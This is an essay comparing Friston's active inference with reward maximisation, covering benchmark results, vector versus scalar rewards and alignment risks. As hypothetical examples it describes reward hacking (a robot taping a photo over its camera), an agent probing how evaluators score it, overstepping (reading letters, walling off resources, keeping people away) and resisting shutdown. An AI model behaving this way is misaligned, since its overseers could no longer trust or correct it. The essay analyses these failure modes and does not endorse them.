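*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* reports that active inference often matches or beats reinforcement learning in simulations and does markedly better in volatile environments. It also describes a 2021 study in which Noor Sajid and colleagues, including Friston, compared an active-inference agent with a Bayesian reinforcement-learning agent. The reinforcement-learning agent used Thompson sampling, which means that it drew one possible world at random from its beliefs and acted as if that world were real. The two agents behaved similarly when the active-inference agent had preferences over outcomes, and both sought information once the reward was gone. This suggests that the gains depend more on having explicit beliefs than on which of the two objectives an agent uses.

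Tschantz and colleagues tested active inference on standard reinforcement-learning benchmarks in 2020, but they used the alternative objective from "Whence the Expected Free Energy?". Wei cites their work among experiments in which the information term led agents to explore more of their environment and often to do better at the task. However, Champion and colleagues warn, citing a 2023 study by some of the same researchers, that an agent can stop exploring altogether if its information term mixes probabilities from the wrong distributions.

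Cooper and Velasquez tested the information term more cleanly by comparing planners that had the same correct model of the world, searched equally far ahead, and differed only in the weight they gave to information. In the Tiger problem, the agent can listen, with 85 per cent accuracy, before choosing one of two options, and a wrong choice carries a penalty of 100. In the bandit task, it can inspect four arms before pulling one, and in the diagnosis task, it has two tests for four conditions. In the inspection tasks, it looks for faults in 8 or 16 components.

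| Task | Reward only: success, mean reward | Information weight 1: success, mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 99.5%, +5.15 | 99.5%, +5.23 |
| Bandit | 69.6%, +5.65 | 87.3%, +6.27 |
| Diagnosis | 89.2%, −2.37 | 97.1%, −1.50 |
| Inspection, 8 components | 73.0%, −17.85 | 87.9%, −20.60 |
| Inspection, 16 components | 78.2%, −46.09 | 86.1%, −45.71 |

The curious planner could earn more reward than the reward-only planner because both looked only two steps ahead in the bandit task and three in diagnosis. With unlimited foresight, the reward-only planner would earn at least as much on average, since it would be computing the maximum. The results therefore fit Wei's view of curiosity as a substitute for planning. In the smaller inspection task, the curious agent diagnosed more components correctly but earned less, because it gathered more information than the reward justified.

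A weight of 1 often fell short of the best choice in Cooper and Velasquez's own tests, although they describe their objective as one that "works out of the box". In the larger inspection task, a weight of 5 earned more than a weight of 1 (−43.51 against −45.71). In 100 randomly generated problems with two hidden states, a weight of 1 came close to the best possible weight in only 9 per cent of cases when the agent planned one step ahead, and in 32 per cent when it planned three.

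AXIOM is a more ambitious agent from VERSES, the company that published Friston's white paper. In *AXIOM*, Heins, Van de Maele, Tschantz and colleagues (2025) gave it 10,000 steps to learn each of ten simple video games from the screen's pixels. It divides the picture into objects and learns how they move and collide, without using a neural network. The researchers compared it with BBF, which learns without a model of the world, and DreamerV3, which learns such a model with neural networks. Over ten runs per game, AXIOM had the highest average score in six games, tied for the best in two, and came last in the other two, Cross and Drive. In Hunt, it scored 206, against 4 for BBF and 6 for DreamerV3.

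This is an impressive result for a system with at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with DreamerV3's 420 million. But it is poor evidence that curiosity helps. When the researchers removed information gain, AXIOM's average score rose in eight of the ten games, although many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. In Cross it rose from −68 to −7. Heins and colleagues explain that the information term encourages the agent to visit states that are informative but punishing. Curiosity might still raise scores in runs longer than 10,000 steps. AXIOM's advantage probably comes from its built-in assumptions about objects, which suit games that the same team designed around objects. AXIOM also receives a reward from each game and plans to obtain it, so the experiment doesn't test Friston's idea of an agent with many kinds of preference.

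Small tasks like these are good for finding out which part of an agent is responsible for its performance, because researchers can remove one part and run the agent again. But results on such tasks can't show which approach would produce general intelligence. Cooper and Velasquez's planners didn't have to learn how their world works, and Heins and colleagues say they have not tried AXIOM on the complicated control tasks common in reinforcement learning.

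### Whether either view could be wrong

Both views face the objection that they can redescribe any behaviour. Whatever an animal does, a theorist can invent a reward that it maximises, for example by assigning +1 to each action it took. A follower of Friston can do the same with preferences, and the definition that Da Costa and colleagues use makes this almost automatic. If a squirrel ignores a nut, one theorist can say that the nut wasn't rewarding and the other that the squirrel didn't expect to eat it, but neither statement explains the behaviour.

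Friston's defenders usually reply by distinguishing the free-energy principle from active inference. The principle describes anything that persists, so no experiment is likely to refute it. An active-inference model is more specific, because it states what the agent believes, what it prefers and how it chooses. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* proposes fitting such models and their rivals to the same human choices and comparing the evidence for each. I think this is a good reply, but it defends only the models. If a model fails, a theorist can change the preferences and keep the principle. Reward theorists are in the same position, since a failed prediction may only mean that they chose the wrong reward.

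According to the paper, current evidence is against people being pure reward maximisers, because they explore both at random and in a directed way, and they keep their options open. But exploring usually brings more reward in the long run, as the paper also acknowledges, so exploration alone can't decide between the two views.

A better test would charge people to look at a useless cue, such as the one in the maze where the food keeps moving. A planner that valued only food would pay nothing, while an agent minimising expected free energy would pay up to an amount that depends on β. For the result to count against either side, both would have to commit to a reward or a set of preferences before the experiment.

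## Scalar reward and the design of AI systems with goals

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object to "Reward Is Enough" for a different reason from Friston's. They accept that intelligent agents maximise reward but deny that reward can be a single number. An animal has to manage hunger, thirst and pain at once, so they think an agent should receive a vector reward, a list with one number for each objective. They agree with Silver and colleagues that a scalar reward could produce some abilities, such as knowledge and imitation, but doubt that it could produce human language in full, because a speaker may want to persuade someone without losing that person's trust.

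### Weighted sums and compromises

"Reward Is Enough" allows for several objectives by giving each one a weight and adding them up. Vamplew and colleagues point out that there are compromises which no set of weights will ever select. Suppose a kitchen robot has three possible plans for the evening, scored for cleanliness and for quiet:

| Plan | Cleanliness | Quiet | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
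| Scrub all night | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Tidy gently | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If cleanliness has weight w and quiet has weight 1 − w, scrubbing is worth 10w, doing nothing is worth 10(1 − w) and gentle tidying is worth 4. Whatever w is, either scrubbing or doing nothing is worth at least 5, so the robot never tidies gently. It would tidy gently if it maximized the lower of its two unweighted scores, because gentle tidying scores 4 on both objectives while each alternative scores 0 on one.

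This rule is also a scalar utility, since it gives each plan one number and the robot picks the plan with the largest. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley largely accept this in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*. Their preferred agent also turns its vector into one number, but it does so internally, after receiving the whole vector. Even a sum favours gentle tidying if each objective has diminishing returns. If the robot takes the square root of each score before adding, gentle tidying gets 2 + 2 = 4 and scrubbing gets only 3.16. The example therefore counts against adding raw scores with fixed weights, but it doesn't rule out a scalar.

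The reply is that reinforcement learning adds up rewards step by step. Suppose the robot reaches (4, 4) by tidying for an hour, which earns (4, 0), and then resting for an hour, which earns (0, 4). The lower number is 0 in both hours, so a reward calculated every hour adds up to 0, although the whole evening is worth 4. Vamplew and colleagues conclude that the designer would have to keep a running total for each objective and withhold the reward until the end, which makes learning slow. This is too pessimistic, because the designer could reward the robot for any rise in the lower total, which gives 0 in the first hour and 4 in the second. But the robot would need to know both totals to predict its reward, so it might as well learn from them directly.

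Randomness causes another problem. If the robot flips a coin each evening to choose between scrubbing and doing nothing, it averages 5 on both objectives, which beats gentle tidying. A family that cares about the average should prefer the coin, but a family that wants every evening to be bearable should not, because one objective gets 0 every time. A robot that receives only one number for each evening, calculated with the protective rule, can serve only the family that wants every evening to be bearable.

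The best argument for vector rewards is that people's priorities change. An agent that learns about each objective separately can work out in advance which plans suit different priorities, and switch when they change. If an agent has seen only the combined number, it can keep what it knows about the world but needs experience of the new reward before it can adapt. A designer could avoid this by telling a scalar agent the current weights and training it on many settings of them, but that would mean keeping the objectives separate, which is most of what Vamplew and colleagues want. They admit that their approach usually takes more computation, and recall that Sutton told them in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

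### Which goals a scalar reward can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies rewards that depend only on the agent's current situation and action. Singh and Precup co-wrote both this paper and "Reward Is Enough". The paper considers three ways of defining a task: as a set of acceptable policies, as a ranking of policies, and as a ranking of possible histories. For each, it proves that there are tasks no such reward can express.

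For example, suppose a robot passes through two rooms, turns left or right in each, and must turn left in exactly one. The acceptable plans are left-right and right-left, and the unacceptable ones are left-left and right-right. Each pair of plans includes each turn in each room once. If each turn in each room has a fixed reward, the two pairs earn the same total, so the acceptable plans can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones.

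A vector reward solves this by counting left and right turns separately. The acceptable plans then score (1, 1) and the others score (2, 0) or (0, 2), so the rule that protects the worse-served objective picks the acceptable ones. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that every set of policies that don't involve chance can be characterised by some vector reward. A scalar reward also works if the robot remembers its first turn as part of its state, because the reward can then be higher when the second turn is different.

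Tasks that no reward can express are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small worlds, most with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, they found some sets that no reward could express. They also proved that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know where a robot will work may therefore be unable to give it the right reward.

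Michael Bowling and colleagues give exact conditions in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between prospects, where a prospect is a probability distribution over histories. A scalar reward of this kind can express the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

- Completeness: for any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
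- Independence: mixing A and B with the same prospect C, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same experience t before two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1.

The value u of an experience t followed by a history h is then

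u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where r is the reward and γ is a discount factor that may vary from one experience to another.

Several familiar goals violate these axioms. Someone who can't compare justice with mercy violates completeness. A rule that safety always comes before speed violates continuity, because no gain in speed can make up for even a tiny chance of injury. The two-room task violates the last axiom, since the better second turn depends on the first.

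Limits on averages violate independence. Suppose a taxi has to earn as much as possible without running down its battery on average. A local trip earns 1 and leaves the charge unchanged, an airport trip earns 3 and uses one unit of charge, and waiting at a charger earns nothing but adds one unit. On its own, the airport trip breaks the limit, so the local trip is better. But if the taxi spends half its time charging, airport trips meet the limit and earn 1.5 on average, while local trips earn 0.5. Mixing both trips with the same alternative has reversed their order, which independence rules out.

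Some of these failures are more serious for a designer than others. More memory solves the two-room task. A taxi that always put safety before speed would never drive, so a designer probably wants some exchange rate between the two. Values that people can't compare are a harder problem, and a vector reward only postpones it, because the agent still has to choose.

### Constraints and targets

Vamplew and colleagues also worry about safety. The pebble collector in "Reward Is Enough" reminds them of the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that uses up the world's resources because its only goal is to make paperclips. They would add separate objectives for safety, law and social norms.

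Glukhov's *Reward is not enough* (2022) attacks the hypothesis more broadly. He argues that the kitchen robot could maximise cleanliness by getting rid of the family, and that it can't learn not to kill by trial and error, so people have to impose that rule from outside. He also compares the hypothesis to behaviourism and to the economist's model of people as maximisers of wealth, which he thinks explains neither innovators nor criminals. Those examples count against treating money as the reward, but a reward theorist can choose a different reward. His argument that people must impose some rules from outside is better, though it applies equally to Friston's artificial agents.

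Friston replaces the single target with many constraints. His agent tries to keep its temperature, its food supply and much else within preferred ranges. This resembles satisficing, or aiming for enough of something rather than as much as possible. Suppose the kitchen robot prefers a score of 5 for both cleanliness and quiet, and its log preference falls by half the squared distance from each target. Scrubbing and doing nothing both score −25, and gentle tidying scores −1. The robot therefore tidies gently, although it still ranks its plans by one number, as all of Friston's agents do. Friston's view of agents' goals is thus close to that of Vamplew and colleagues, while his account of how agents choose is close to that of Silver and colleagues.

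Targets like these also weaken the biological argument for vectors. Vamplew and colleagues say that no single signal could combine pain with hunger, because pain needs an immediate response and hunger can wait for hours or days. But a squirrel's energy reserves reflect how much it has eaten. The value of a nut can depend on those reserves, and eating and escaping can then be compared on a single scale at each moment.

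Satisficing removes one danger, since an agent that wants a hundred pebbles has no reason to collect a million. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, suggests that a "paperclip stabilizer" might be less threatening than a maximiser. However, an agent with a strong preference for exactly a hundred pebbles can always make itself a little more certain of keeping them, and the target doesn't limit how far it will go to protect them. It might build walls around them or stop people from coming near.

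### How each kind of goal goes wrong

A reinforcement learning agent receives its goal as a reward signal, whereas an active inference agent's goal is part of its generative model, in the form of prior preferences. In *Active Inference* (2026), Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, including Friston, describe these preferences as the agent's desires and argue that people should govern highly capable agents by influencing these desires. Knowing where to find a goal and being able to edit it would help engineers, but they would still have to get the goal right.

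Kiefer describes a cleaning robot that switches off its camera because its reward depends on seeing no mess. This is reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designer didn't intend. Preferences over observations have the same weakness. Suppose an active-inference robot's preferences assign a probability of 0.99 to seeing a clean kitchen. The robot can clean, which works nine times in ten, or tape a photograph of a clean kitchen over its lens. If the camera has no other faults, there is no ambiguity, and the expected free energy is 0.14 for cleaning and 0.01 for the photograph. The robot chooses the photograph because its expected free energy is lower. The designer could define the preferences over the real state of the kitchen instead, but this only helps if the robot's model distinguishes a clean kitchen from a picture of one.

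Writing goals as probabilities can also lead a system to prefer the wrong plan. Suppose a designer wants a robot to avoid breaking glasses, and gives "no breakage" a preference of 0.9 and "breakage" a preference of 0.1. A clumsy plan that breaks a glass one time in ten matches those preferences exactly, so its risk is 0. A careful plan that never breaks a glass has a risk of ln(1/0.9) = 0.105, so the robot prefers the clumsy plan. If the designer raises the preference for no breakage to 0.999, the risk becomes 0.367 for the clumsy plan and 0.001 for the careful one, and the robot prefers the careful plan.

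Calling active inference risk-averse is therefore misleading. Friston's "risk" measures how far the predicted outcomes differ from the preferred ones, whereas people usually mean the chance of harm. The two agree only if the designer gives harm a low enough probability in the robot's preferences. The robot must also predict the harm using its own model. If it has learned a model in which the clumsy plan never breaks anything, it will not distinguish that plan from the careful one.

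Learning can also add goals that nobody specified. Active-inference researchers call built-in preferences, such as the one for a normal body temperature, "fixed priors". Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on complex systems and AI alignment, explains to the podcaster Filan in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* that other goals grow out of ordinary learning. A person learns to expect to be wearing a sweater in cold weather, and this expectation makes them pick one up on the way out. A designer could inspect every fixed prior in an artificial agent and still miss a learned expectation that works as a goal.

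### Curiosity as a means or an end

Friston's agents value information for its own sake, so they have a reason to investigate even when the answer makes no difference to their task. A household robot of this kind might ask its owner useful questions about what "clean" means. It might also read the owner's letters, or press an unfamiliar switch to find out what it does.

Wilson and colleagues suggest counting information only about the kinds of observation that an agent has preferences about, so that it explores what it wants to obtain or avoid. This restriction would stop a robot from reading letters if it had no preferences about their contents. It would also bring Friston's agent closer to a reward maximiser, for which curiosity is always a means to reward.

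Suppose an AI agent taking a test tries to find out how its evaluators will score it. Both theories can explain this, because knowing how the scoring works helps the agent score higher and also reduces its uncertainty. Such behaviour is therefore not evidence for one theory over the other.

### Reading a learned model

Wilson and colleagues argue that active inference is unusually transparent, because an observer can inspect an agent's beliefs, preferences and predictions and trace how they led to an action. They illustrate this with a small maze with three actions and four possible observations. They set the agent's beliefs by hand, so they know what every variable means.

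An agent that learns its own model offers no such guarantee. Its engineers might find that a variable has a probability of 0.8 without knowing what the variable stands for. Wilson and colleagues say that explanation is easier when each variable corresponds to a meaningful feature of the environment, but whether the variables do so depends on how someone builds the model. AXIOM, the game-playing agent from VERSES, has a learned model that people can partly read because its designers made it represent the screen as objects. A reward maximiser that planned with the same model would be just as readable. Vamplew and colleagues claim a similar advantage for vector rewards, since an agent could explain that it took a slightly slower route to halve the chance of hitting someone.

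Wilson and colleagues also measure agency in the maze by empowerment, the most information that an agent's choice of action can carry about what it will observe next. The agent starts with 1 bit. If it enters either arm, it is trapped and its empowerment falls to 0. If it looks at the cue first, all three actions lead to different predictable results and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. Wilson and colleagues infer that as empowerment increases, people must govern agents less through external controls and more by shaping preferences.

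A maze in which nobody tried to control the agent is weak evidence for this. The measure also depends on how the programmer describes the task. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that in a standard software version of the maze, with 24 possible observations, empowerment is already at its maximum before the agent moves. It would be unwise to remove a physical safeguard because of a measure that changes when someone relabels the observations.

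### Language models and what agents have at stake

Kulveit and co-authors have described language models as atypical active-inference agents. During its initial training, a model predicts text much as a brain predicts sensations, but it doesn't act. Once people use it, its outputs change the world, for instance when someone posts them online. A person who moves a hand sees the result at once, but Kulveit told Filan in 2024 that the feedback loop for language models was still incomplete, because the effects of a model's actions returned to its training slowly or not at all.

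A coding agent sees its test results within seconds, so the only part of its feedback loop that is still slow is the step from those results to lasting learning. This reading explains little about such a model's preferences. Training by reward may have shaped them, and an active-inference theorist can still describe them as prior preferences.

Some of Friston's sympathisers ask whether an artificial agent can want anything. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) are hopeful, arguing in *The Problem of Meaning* that minimising expected free energy could give such an agent its own standard for judging whether things are going well. Their main example is a simulated bacterium that switches between swimming towards food and tumbling to change direction, based on changes in free energy.

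But they leave a serious objection unanswered. The simulated bacterium has no body to maintain, and it doesn't take in matter or energy to keep itself going. A real bacterium continues to exist only because of what it does, so food matters to it. In the simulation, food matters only because a programmer gave it a value. The same would be true for any artificial agent whose survival didn't depend on its actions.

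Kiefer, whose affiliations include VERSES, thinks that no ordinary digital computer could run such an agent, even with free energy as its objective. He argues that motivation in living things comes from physical fluctuations in their bodies, and that digital hardware suppresses such fluctuations so that its code will run reliably. On his account, we should expect reward hacking from software that lacks real motivation. This explanation is doubtful because people, who do have real motivation, also stimulate their own reward systems with drugs, as Kiefer notes.

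Whether an agent cares about anything may matter less for safety than it seems. The robot with the photograph over its lens leaves the kitchen dirty either way. Having something at stake could even make an agent more dangerous, because it would have its own reason to resist being switched off.
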